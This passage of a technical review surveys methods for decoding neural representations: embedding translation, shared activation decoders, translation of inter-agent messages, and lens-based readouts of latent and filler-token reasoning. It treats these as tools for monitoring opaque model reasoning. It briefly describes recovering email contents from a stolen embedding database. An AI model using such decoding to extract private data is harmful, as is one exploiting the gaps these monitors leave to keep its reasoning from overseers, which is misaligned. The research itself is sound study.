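Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed the need for pairs. They used text embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Their system, vec2vec, receives a large collection of embeddings from each of two models. The collections come from different texts, and vec2vec isn't told which embeddings correspond.

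To translate from the first model to the second, an adapter $A_1$ maps an embedding into a shared space, a network $T$ processes it there, and a second adapter $B_2$ maps the result into the second model's space:

$$F_1 = B_2\circ T\circ A_1$$

During training, another network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while vec2vec is trained to make them indistinguishable. This alone would not be enough to preserve meaning, because a system could turn the embedding of every text about football into a plausible embedding of a text about cooking, and the collection as a whole might still look genuine. Jha and colleagues therefore add three requirements. An embedding must come out nearly unchanged when it passes through the shared space and back to its own model, and when it is translated to the other model and back. The embeddings of two texts must also be about as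 similar after translation as before.

The researchers trained each translator on a million embeddings per model, made from user questions and Wikipedia answers. They then checked how often the correct embedding was the closest match to the translation. The table gives the range across pairs of models built on different base networks.

| Texts or models tested | Correct embedding is the closest match |
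|---|---|
| Questions and answers like those in training | 82–100%, out of 8,192 candidates |
| Tweets | 53–100%, out of 800 |
| Medical records | 1–60%, out of 8,192 |
| Translation to or from CLIP, a model also trained on images | 0–72%, out of 8,192 |

An outsider could use this to read a stolen database of embeddings from an unknown model. Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 company emails, then applied an existing method for recovering text. For some pairs of models, another language model judged that the recovered text revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails. The text recovered from an email that began "The following expense report is ready for approval" was a garbled line about an "upcoming expense statement".

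These results are consistent with the proof that a latent code does not fix its own meaning. In the small network that answered "yes" or "no" about animals, the two states were equally common, so no amount of unlabelled data could show which was which. A million text embeddings form a much more irregular cloud, and there may be only one good way to align one model's cloud with another's. The meanings also come from outside the first model's embeddings, because the investigator can run the second model on any text.

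The method needs a lot of data. With only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, it ranked the correct match first 1% of the time, compared with 81% with 50,000. Training is also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. More importantly, all these models had learned the same task, placing similar texts close together. Activations from the middle of two chatbots have no such shared purpose, and vec2vec has not been shown to translate them.

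### How far the agreement goes

Huh and colleagues based their hypothesis largely on comparing image models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. For each item, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the image model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model. The score, which is the fraction of items that appear in both lists, was higher for more capable language models.

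Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this with much larger collections. For one pair of models, the score was 0.135 with 1,024 items, so the lists had between one and two items out of ten in common. With 15 million items it fell to 0.008, which is still far above chance, but the two models almost never agree on the closest neighbours when there are this many to choose from. Both models may match a car with the same item in a small collection because it contains only one other car. When there are many cars, the image model picks those in the same pose, while the language model picks captions that name the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

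Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that measures comparing all the distances in a collection at once give higher scores to wider and deeper networks, even when the networks have nothing in common. One reason is that researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to estimate the scores that would arise by chance, then corrected for them. After the correction, the correlation with language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on ten neighbours. They therefore propose that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between items.

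Neither criticism is conclusive. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies disagree partly because their criteria differ in strength. The correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best match among many layers. For one family of models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, but the trend kept its direction when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead. They also attribute at least part of the score's collapse in large collections to the fixed number of neighbours, since the ten nearest neighbours are much closer together among 15 million items than among 1,024. The score stays fairly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. Koepke and colleagues found this too, but they think it shows that only coarse structure is shared.

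*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks share relations between items on a large scale as well as locally. Its large-scale evidence comes from the shortest network of links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the local one.

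Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between two models of the same kind held up in large collections, so the dispute about images and text matters less for a decoder than it may seem. Translation between two language models is more promising than translation between a language model and an image model. Coarse agreement would also be enough to transfer a decoder for topics, though not one for exact facts.

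Even if two networks' representations converged completely, this would give only a map between their codes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a further criterion for what a state is about, researchers risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. For example, if two networks both recognise wolves by the snow in the background, their states may match perfectly, but a decoder that labels the shared state "wolf" will be wrong about both.

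### One decoder with many adapters

The *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) is the most direct attempt to build one verbal decoder for several language models. Its decoder is a language model that answers questions, usually Qwen3-4B. An adapter converts one activation from the model under study, called the donor, into a series of artificial embeddings, which go in front of the question as if they were words. Each layer of each donor has its own adapter.

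Training has two stages. In the first, the decoder stays fixed while the adapter learns to produce embeddings that let the decoder reconstruct the donor's text. In the second, the adapter trains together with a small set of extra weights in the decoder, on about 950,000 questions and answers. Some questions are about a fact, such as a person's profession, and others call for a classification or the gist of the text. A version that needs less training reuses the extra weights from one donor and trains only a new adapter for the next.

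The table compares the results with those of decoders that read only their own model. ROUGE-L measures how much of the correct answer's wording the decoder reproduces in the same order, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare the two answers' meanings. A perfect answer scores 1 on both.

| Method | ROUGE-L / BERTScore, Qwen3-4B as donor | ROUGE-L / BERTScore, Llama-3.1-8B as donor |
|---|---|---|
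| Universal Activation Verbalizer, donor as its own decoder | 0.254 / 0.344 | 0.286 / 0.379 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, Qwen3-4B as decoder | same as above | 0.274 / 0.369 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer, new adapter only | 0.260 / 0.347 | 0.257 / 0.346 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.198 / 0.234 | 0.273 / 0.362 |
| LatentQA | 0.235 / 0.327 | 0.285 / 0.370 |
| Patchscopes | 0.065 / −0.190 | 0.071 / −0.147 |

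Reading Llama's activations with Qwen instead of Llama lowered the scores by only about 0.01, so they stayed close to those of the specialised decoders. The same Qwen decoder also worked with two Gemma models and with Yi-1.5-34B, which is more than eight times the decoder's size. Using a smaller decoder can save a good deal of computation. For a donor with 12 billion parameters, a 4-billion-parameter decoder needed 11.6 processor-hours for each pass through the second stage's training data, compared with 26.5 when the donor was its own decoder.

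"Universal" here means that different donors can share a decoder. The decoder can read a new donor only after someone has run that donor on a large set of known texts, saved the activations and trained an adapter for the chosen layer. The term also doesn't imply that the decoder can handle any content. A version trained only on classification and gist had a BERTScore of 0.143 on questions of fact, compared with 0.361 when the training included such questions.

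The activations contributed to the answers. Without them, the trained decoder still did fairly well at classification, presumably because it had learned which answers were common, but it did much worse on facts and gist. All the questions concerned texts of at most 64 tokens that the donor had just read, so the results neither rule out text inversion nor show that a shared decoder can report a plan or a motive.

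Li and colleagues had less success when they used Ministral-8B to read activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The LatentQA decoder's accuracy at naming a country's currency fell from 79% when Llama read its own activations to 0% when Ministral read them. Its accuracy on an athlete's sport fell from 84% to 20%, and it was at most 8% on the other four kinds of question. Patchscopes, with a fitted map between the two models, was slightly more accurate on currencies than when Llama read itself (13% against 9%), but its accuracy at naming the right country for a food fell from 11% to 0%.

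The difference may come from how the decoders learned the new code. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to answer questions directly from Llama's activations, whereas the *Universal Activation Verbalizer* first learns to reconstruct text from them. Omitting this first stage made its answers worse, but not as bad as those of Li and colleagues' decoder. The tests also differ, because Li and colleagues used a kind of question that was not in their decoder's training. This is harder but closer to what an investigator would need.

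### Networks that keep training

A decoder can also stop working on the network it was built for. Dingeto trained linear probes on partly trained models, then continued training the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes performed close to chance in all six cases.

The information had not disappeared. Dingeto ran the same texts through the earlier and later versions of a model and fitted an affine map between the two sets of activations:

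$$h_{\text{earlier}}\approx A\,h_{\text{later}}+b$$

Here $A$ is a matrix and $b$ is a list of constants. Fitting them requires activations from both versions but no labels. With this correction, the probes regained their full performance in all nine cases tested. A rotation alone undid about half of the drift. Undoing the rest required stretching or skewing the activations along about 16 to 64 directions, and relative representations would not correct for such stretching or skewing.

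Anyone who monitors a model during training can therefore manage the problem if they keep an earlier copy and refit the map regularly. Models that receive only light additional training may not need the map, since Activation Oracles and natural language autoencoders still work on them. But realignment restores access only to what the old probe could read. If the model has since learned a new concept or lost an old one, no map to the earlier activations will reveal the change.

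Dingeto suggests that adapters should transfer probes between different models for the same reason. The results of the *Universal Activation Verbalizer* also suggest this, although two versions of one model share a history that separately trained models lack.

### Translating messages by the beliefs they induce

A message between agents has a receiver, so an investigator can ask what the receiver learns from it. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein) applies this idea to small networks that had learned to cooperate by exchanging lists of numbers. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection. They might send their exact coordinates or only announce when they enter and leave, and an investigator cannot tell which from the numbers.

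Ordinary machine translation learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but nobody speaks both English and the cars' code. A person and a network in the same situation may also choose to communicate different things. Andreas and colleagues therefore treat two messages as equivalent if they give a listener the same beliefs. Let $x_a$ be what the sender observes and $x_b$ what the listener observes. After receiving the message $z$, the listener's belief about the sender's situation is

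$$\beta(z,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z,x_b)\;\propto\;p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)$$

This is Bayes' rule. A situation becomes more credible if a sender in that situation would be likely to send $z$. The distance between a message $z$ and a possible translation $z'$ is the average difference between the beliefs they induce:

$$q(z,z')=\mathbb E\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z,X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z',X_b)\big)\,\middle|\,z,z'\right]$$

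The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two beliefs are the same and grows as they differ. Suppose a car's message makes the listener 90% sure that the other car is in the north and 10% sure that it is in the south. If the phrase "at the top" leads to beliefs of 80% and 20%, the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.04$$

A phrase that leaves the listener at 50% and 50% has a divergence of about 0.37, so "at the top" is the better translation.

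A translator could instead choose the phrase that makes the listener act correctly, but Andreas and colleagues show that this can require a false translation. In their example, a speaker wants to refer to a hexagon, and the listener's language only distinguishes shapes with few sides from shapes with many. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small". The hexagon is large, and only the word "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever, so a translator that optimizes only for the outcome would tell the listener that a hexagon has few sides.

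Matching beliefs still gives some assurance about actions. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and every translation has a distance of at most $D$, a rational listener loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward. This guarantee is loose, since it allows a loss of about 0.28 even when $D=0.04$.

The researchers collected phrases from about 400 driving games between people and matched them with the networks' messages. To test a translation, they gave a listener two situations and asked which one the sender had been in. The networks identified the right situation 85% of the time from each other's messages. A simulated human listener did so 57% of the time from the English translations, compared with 50% for random phrases and 45% for the phrases that people used most often in similar situations. Translation from English to the networks' code reached 61%. The method worked better in simpler games about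 colours and birds.

The approach defines meaning clearly enough to score, which few decoders do. But it needs a model of which situations are possible and how likely a sender is to produce each message in each one. Such a model is feasible for two cars at an intersection but much harder to build for a language model, whose messages can be about anything. The translator can also choose only from phrases people have used in the game, so if none induces a similar belief, it returns the nearest one anyway.

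### Messages between language models

Language-model agents usually exchange much larger messages. LatentMAS runs several copies of one model in sequence. The first agent reads its material and may then reason for some steps without writing text. The system then places that agent's key-value cache in front of the next agent's cache, layer by layer. KVComm sends only some layers of the cache, and C2C trains a network to convert one model's cache into another's format.

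The developers of such systems credit benchmark improvements to the thoughts the agents exchange. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiver the cache from a different task. This cache is as well formed as the right one, so accuracy should fall if the content matters.

They first built a task that the receiver could not solve alone. The sender saw four invented facts, for example that "invyqqz" keeps the signal word "zevrlel". The receiver saw only a question about which of four names went with a given word. The table shows how often it answered correctly, averaged over three runs of 500 questions with Qwen3-8B as the receiver.

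| System | Right cache | Cache from another task | Cache with irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% | 21% |

LatentMAS clearly transmits content. When the receiver was given the cache from another task, its accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, because it read that cache correctly and about 64% of its answers matched that task's facts. KVComm transmitted some of the content, using 11 of 36 layers. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the facts through C2C, although they tested only its released version and do not claim that its gains on other tasks are spurious.

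They then ran LatentMAS on standard benchmarks, where the receiver has the whole question and can often solve it alone. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B answered 93.68% correctly with either the right or the wrong cache. On science questions, it scored 96.60% with the right cache and 96.96% with the wrong one. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, any effect of having the right cache was smaller than 2.8 percentage points, the average gain that LatentMAS's developers had reported. The largest advantage from the right cache was 1.5 points.

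On medical questions, replacing the cache with another patient's lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, while filling it with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7. The receiver evidently needed a normal cache in that position, but it made little difference which one. With only the zero test, the 14.7-point drop might have been mistaken for the value of the sender's thoughts. Even if a decoder described the sender's cache accurately, the description would not explain why the receiver answered correctly.

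### Using a message and explaining it

A neural network can use another network's message almost perfectly even when people cannot translate it. *Neural Babel* (UniReps, 2025) tested both how well a network used messages and how well they could be translated. One network saw five objects and a subset of them chosen by a rule such as "blue" or "red and circle". It sent 12 numbers to a second network, which had to decide whether each object belonged to the subset. The second network was right 99.56% of the time.

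A large component shared by all the messages obscured the differences between rules. The average cosine was 0.908 between messages for the same rule and 0.865 between messages for different rules. Subtracting the average can reveal such differences. For example, the messages (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions after their average, (10, 0), is subtracted. When the researchers subtracted the average from the real messages, the average cosine fell to 0.246 for the same rule and −0.069 for different rules. The standard deviations were about 0.5, so even messages for the same rule often differed greatly.

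The researchers then trained a network to translate the messages into rules of up to three words, using more than a million examples with known answers. It got the whole rule right 38% of the time. One reason for the errors was that it chose each word separately, and 39% of its output was not a valid rule. Another was that sometimes more than one rule fit. If all the blue objects in a group are circles and all the circles are blue, "blue" and "circle" select the same objects, so the receiver can select the right ones without distinguishing between the two rules. Counting any rule that selected the right objects raised the translator's score to 43%, or 71% among valid rules.

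The receiver's knowledge of the code is in its weights, and it outputs only a decision. Many interpretations of a message can lead to the same decision, and sometimes the decision hardly depends on the message. In the driving game, Andreas and colleagues replayed the actions and messages of human players and translated the messages for a network that drove the other car. The pair completed 67% of games with the best translations and 64% with random ones, so their success rate was a poor measure of translation quality.

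An advantage of using a language model as the receiver is that people can question it in words. In the task with invented facts, Qwen3-8B answered questions about text it had never seen, using only the sender's cache. A spare copy of the receiver could therefore decode the kind of message the receiver takes, without additional training. It would have the same weaknesses as other verbal decoders, though, so an investigator would have to swap the caches and see whether the answer changes before attributing the answer to the message.

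## Experiments on reasoning that is never written down

A model that reasons in latent states sends messages to itself. Researchers have studied such reasoning mostly on problems whose intermediate steps they already know, and they have often found those steps just by checking which words a state makes most likely. They have also found states that make no difference to the answer, and models that reach the right answer without the expected steps.

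### Three ways to reason without writing

In the Coconut design, a model takes its final activation as its next input embedding instead of a written word. Researchers call each such activation a latent token. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe explain in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), a Coconut model first learns to reason in writing, and training then replaces the written steps with latent tokens one at a time until no written steps remain. A related design, CODI, trains a model to reason both in writing and in latent tokens, and pushes the two versions towards the same activation at a key token. Both designs run for a fixed number of latent steps before returning to ordinary text.

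Other models loop their layers, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly does. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, a core of four layers that runs repeatedly, and two closing layers. The core receives the processed input again on every pass. Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Wang and Reid (2026) stress in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* that Ouro's training scores the model's predictions at the end of every loop, while Huginn's scores only the final output.

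The third approach, which needs no special design, is to put meaningless filler tokens, such as dots or a counting sequence, between the question and the answer. The model can use the extra positions for computation. Latent tokens and loops increase a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation it can run without a readable step. Filler tokens add only parallel computation, because each layer still takes input only from the layers below it.

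### Reading a state through the model's own vocabulary

A language model already contains a decoder for its last layer, the matrix $W_U$ that turns the final activation into a score for every token. The logit lens applies this matrix to an activation $h$ from an earlier layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The method needs no training, but it assumes that the earlier layer uses the same code as the last one.

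Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for differences between layers with the Jacobian lens. They measure how a tiny change to an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final activation at that position and all later ones, then average the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

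Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the output matrix scores "rabbit" by the first and "carrot" by the second. For the activation (0, 2), the logit lens ranks "carrot" higher. If the remaining layers usually swap the two numbers, $J_\ell$ is the matrix that swaps them. Then $J_\ell h_\ell$ = (2, 0), so the Jacobian lens ranks "rabbit" higher.

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts picks out words the model could say in a suitable context, even if it won't say them in this one. Fitting the lens requires access to the weights and some ordinary text, but no labelled states. The fitting has to be repeated for each network, as does the training of natural language autoencoders.

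When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens finds "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such replacements produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 reached the top of the lens's list in successively later layers.

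### A small share of the activation

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "global workspace" for the part of a state that the lens can read. The term comes from a theory that the brain broadcasts a small selection of its activity to many processes at once. In the middle layers, about 25 of the lens's word directions are active at a typical position, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance of the activations.

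That figure is a share of variance and doesn't measure how much meaning the readable part carries. To find out what the readable part does, the researchers split the direction that represents a concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. Swapping the readable parts brought the new item into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainders.

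This result follows partly from the method, because the lens is designed to find directions that affect the model's output. The evidence about unspoken intermediate steps is less circular. In those experiments, swapping the readable parts changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainders did so in 28%. The second figure fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the readable part from changing in response. For this kind of reasoning, the answer seems to depend mostly on a small part of the state.

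Other computations bypass the representations that the lens reads, so a model can use a quantity that the lens does not show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the components for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The basic lens also covers only single-token concepts, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

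### Latent tokens that carry the steps, and latent tokens that do nothing

It helps to check that a model needs a latent token before decoding it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six latent tokens. They cut the latent reasoning short and compared the resulting answers with the originals. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning to reach their final answers.

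The latent models had done well on these problems, apparently because of their training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this with models that, after the same training, could answer immediately, reason in writing or use latent tokens. Compared with answering immediately, using latent tokens changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on the logic problems. On arithmetic, the change ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 5.9.

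Models trained only for latent reasoning needed their latent tokens for arithmetic, and the steps could often be read with the logit lens. One problem asks how long Carmen takes to solve three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top token was 30 at one latent step, 40 at a later one, and then 70, the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten highest-ranked tokens at each step for a complete known solution, taking numbers from the question where necessary. They found one for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of wrong ones. They found solutions borrowed from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five attempts per problem.

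Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that does not need a known solution. It proposes a calculation that would explain a decoded number, changes one of the inputs in the question, and checks whether the decoded number changes as the calculation predicts. If each crossword took 12 minutes, for example, the 30 should become 36. For the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small, this confirmed a full chain of steps for 67% of correct answers when every step had to pass three such checks, and for 93% when one was enough. The success rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so failure to find a readable chain is a sign that the answer may be wrong. They do not claim that the model uses the steps they decode.

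Causal tests on other tasks have mostly been discouraging. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave each model the reasoning it had produced for a different multiple-choice question. The table shows the effect on accuracy.

| Model | Own written steps | Another question's written steps | Own latent tokens | Another question's latent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
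| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

The wrong latent tokens barely affected accuracy, though they changed 8% to 23% of individual answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent tokens are placeholders and not reasoning. But they trained the models to use latent tokens on one of the logic datasets where Dilgren and Wiegreffe later found such tokens unnecessary, so the tokens may never have needed to contain anything useful.

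Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, take the opposite view and describe latent tokens as faithful, compressed reasoning steps. They found that a linear map could convert latent tokens into close matches for the activations at the ends of written steps. Such a map could succeed only because both sets of activations come from the same problem, much as a strong probe can find information that the model never uses. Their edits to latent tokens changed up to 24% of answers, but they used the correct answer to choose the direction of the edits. Their other interventions support the sceptics. Removing all the latent tokens changed only 10.7% of answers, and transplanting another problem's tokens changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for written reasoning.

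Kshirsagar (2026) found a similar result with a chess model in *The Weight of Silence*. The model made legal moves as often as before when its latent tokens were replaced with random noise or one fixed vector, but almost never when they were all set to zero. Similarly, on medical questions, another patient's key-value cache worked nearly as well as the right one.

### Sums behind a row of dots

Filler tokens make a cleaner test, because the visible text has no content and the models have no special training to use it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, note that a 2023 experiment found no benefit from replacing written reasoning with dots. More recent models do benefit. Using a count to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

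Brauer and colleagues studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Adding filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. The researchers then tried to read the intermediate results from the states at the filler positions.

The procedure applies the logit lens to the second half of the layers at every filler position. It subtracts each token's average probability across examples, which removes tokens that are always likely, and adds up what remains over these layers and positions. This gives a list of 50 tokens for each example. A second language model, the judge, is given the list but not the question and guesses what the original model was computing. The table gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the intermediate results were among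 the first two tokens on the list or the judge's first two guesses.

| Task | Model | List alone | With the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Recall two facts and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Recall two facts and add them | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
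| Recall a name and give one of its letters | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Solve a system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

Some of the correct answers may have come from the judge's own knowledge rather than the lists. Many of the sums used atomic numbers, and the lists often contained the names of the elements. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the judge still named both correct numbers in 39% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28% for Kimi K2, presumably by recalling the elements' atomic numbers. This is a mild form of text inversion. The judge has no such help with the equations, where the list alone recovered 82%.

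The states also affect the answer. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the cache at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the second run's possible answers, and the model gave it 13% of the time. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, the first fact appeared early in the filler and the second later. Copying only the 12 positions that held the first fact produced 93% of the effect of copying all of them.

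The readout can also show where a mistake occurred. When DeepSeek V3 gave the wrong sum for two numerical facts, the readout usually contained both numbers but not their total, so the model had recalled the facts and failed to add them.

Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with separate, nameable intermediate results and to models that nobody has trained to hide anything. The method needs the full hidden states, so outsiders can use it only on models with open weights. It would also miss information in directions that the output matrix does not read.

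### Agreement with the output is not a reading of the reasoning

A simple measure of readability can be misleading in looped models. Wang and Reid applied the logit lens throughout each model and measured how often the top token matched the one the model wrote next. In Huginn's repeated layers, the two matched at 15% to 25% of positions on every pass. In Ouro, they matched at 1% to 7% of positions in the middle of a loop and at 64% to 71% at the ends of loops, where predictions were scored during training. These figures come from only eight prompts, but the contrast within Ouro is too large to be due to chance.

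They suggest that Huginn is readable throughout because its training varied the number of passes, so the output layer had to work with states from many depths. This had much the same effect as scoring each state.

None of this measures how well anyone can read the reasoning. A decoder that always returned the final answer would match the output perfectly but reveal no intermediate steps. The tuned lens, another relative of the logit lens, has this weakness because it is trained to match the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer.

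Latent content can also be readable when agreement is low. For the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the Jacobian lens found only words such as "boots" and "footwear" in Ouro's first loop. From the second loop on, it found "Italy", the intermediate step to the answer. A measure of agreement would count "Italy" as a failure because the next word of the text is the currency.

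The lens can fail without any obvious sign. Wang and Reid first fitted one that related all of Ouro's states to its final output, and it returned punctuation for the first three loops. Lenses that targeted the end of each loop returned meaningful content from the second loop on. In Huginn, a lens was reliable only within about two passes of its target state. When the researchers spaced the target states unevenly, concepts seemed to accumulate over the passes, but this apparent accumulation disappeared when they fitted a lens for every pass.

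A stable readout does not mean that the state stores the content being read, either. Huginn's answer to a riddle stayed readable through all sixteen passes. The researchers then swapped the input that the core receives on every pass for that of a slightly different riddle. The model gave the new riddle's answer in all 30 trials, even when they made the swap as late as pass 12. Huginn was evidently recomputing the answer from its input all along.

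Loops can also simplify decoding, because a model whose states nearly repeat on every pass may need a decoder fitted to only one pass. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that three of four looped models, including Huginn, settle into a cycle in which each layer produces nearly the same state on every pass. The states of the fourth, Ouro, keep drifting. In several models, each pass also repeats the stages that an ordinary network goes through once. For Huginn, the lenses that Wang and Reid fitted separately for passes 8 and 12 were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9991.

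### Right answers without the expected steps

A decoder can also fail because the expected step never took place. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained small looped models only on the final answers to problems with many steps. In one task, the model starts with a number $s$ and repeatedly applies

$$s \;\to\; (s\cdot x+1) \bmod M$$

with a new multiplier $x$ each time. One of the designs learned to solve longer chains with $M=50$ than it had seen in training, but the logit lens recovered most of the intermediate numbers only weakly. They became clear mainly near the end.

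A possible reason is that different numbers can lead to the same result. If the next multiplier is 4, both 3 and 28 lead to 13, since 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and 28 × 4 + 1 = 113, which leaves 13 after division by 50. A model with access to the next multiplier does not need to distinguish 3 from 28. With a prime number such as 11 in place of 50, different numbers lead to different results unless the multiplier is a multiple of 11. The model that learned this version had much more readable steps. The same design also showed nearly every intermediate entity in a task of following links between entities, where each step keeps different entities distinct. Liang and colleagues therefore think that the models skip details when the task allows it. A decoder that looked for 3 would fail on a state that does not distinguish 3 from 28, but one that could report "3 or 28" might succeed.

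The experiments also found content that was readable but no longer usable. In the second of the two designs, an intermediate entity remained decodable 97% of the time after further loops, but the model could hardly use it for the next step. The probability of the correct next entity fell from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding a single direction to the state restored that probability to 0.70 without changing which entity the state represented. A decoder that named the entity correctly would not have shown whether the network could still use it.

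### Content with no short wording

Kshirsagar explains that the main attraction of latent tokens is that each could hold several candidate steps at once, while a written step commits the model to one word. Coconut's developers thought their model explored several branches of a logic problem in parallel this way. The finding that such models answer equally well without latent tokens counts against this, though Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that some search may happen while the model reads the question.

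Gurnee and colleagues tested more directly whether a state can hold two options. They blended the embeddings of two country names and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was usually close to the state for one country or the other. The model therefore tends to resolve this kind of ambiguity early. The result may not extend to choices between plans, which may be useful to leave open.

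If a state does hold several options, a ranked list of words is a poor way to report them. In one of the sums that Brauer and colleagues decoded, 77 and 35 both appeared because the model was adding them. They could also appear if a model were undecided between them. A useful decoder has to distinguish values used together from alternatives, and show how likely each alternative is.

A probability distribution over a few options can be described in one sentence, such as "the rhyme will be 'fight' with probability 60% and 'light' with probability 40%". Distributions over combinations are harder to describe. If a state represents beliefs about 20 yes-or-no questions and the answers are independent, 20 probabilities are enough. If every combination of answers has its own probability, a full description takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, numbers. No activation can hold a million unrelated probabilities,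 so such a distribution must follow some pattern. Describing the pattern could take far fewer numbers or words, although human languages may have no word for the pattern itself.

Length alone is therefore not the obstacle. An exact description always exists in a trivial sense, because the prompt and a copy of the network together determine the state, but a reader would learn nothing from it. A long description is useful only if someone can draw conclusions from it that they could not draw from the prompt.

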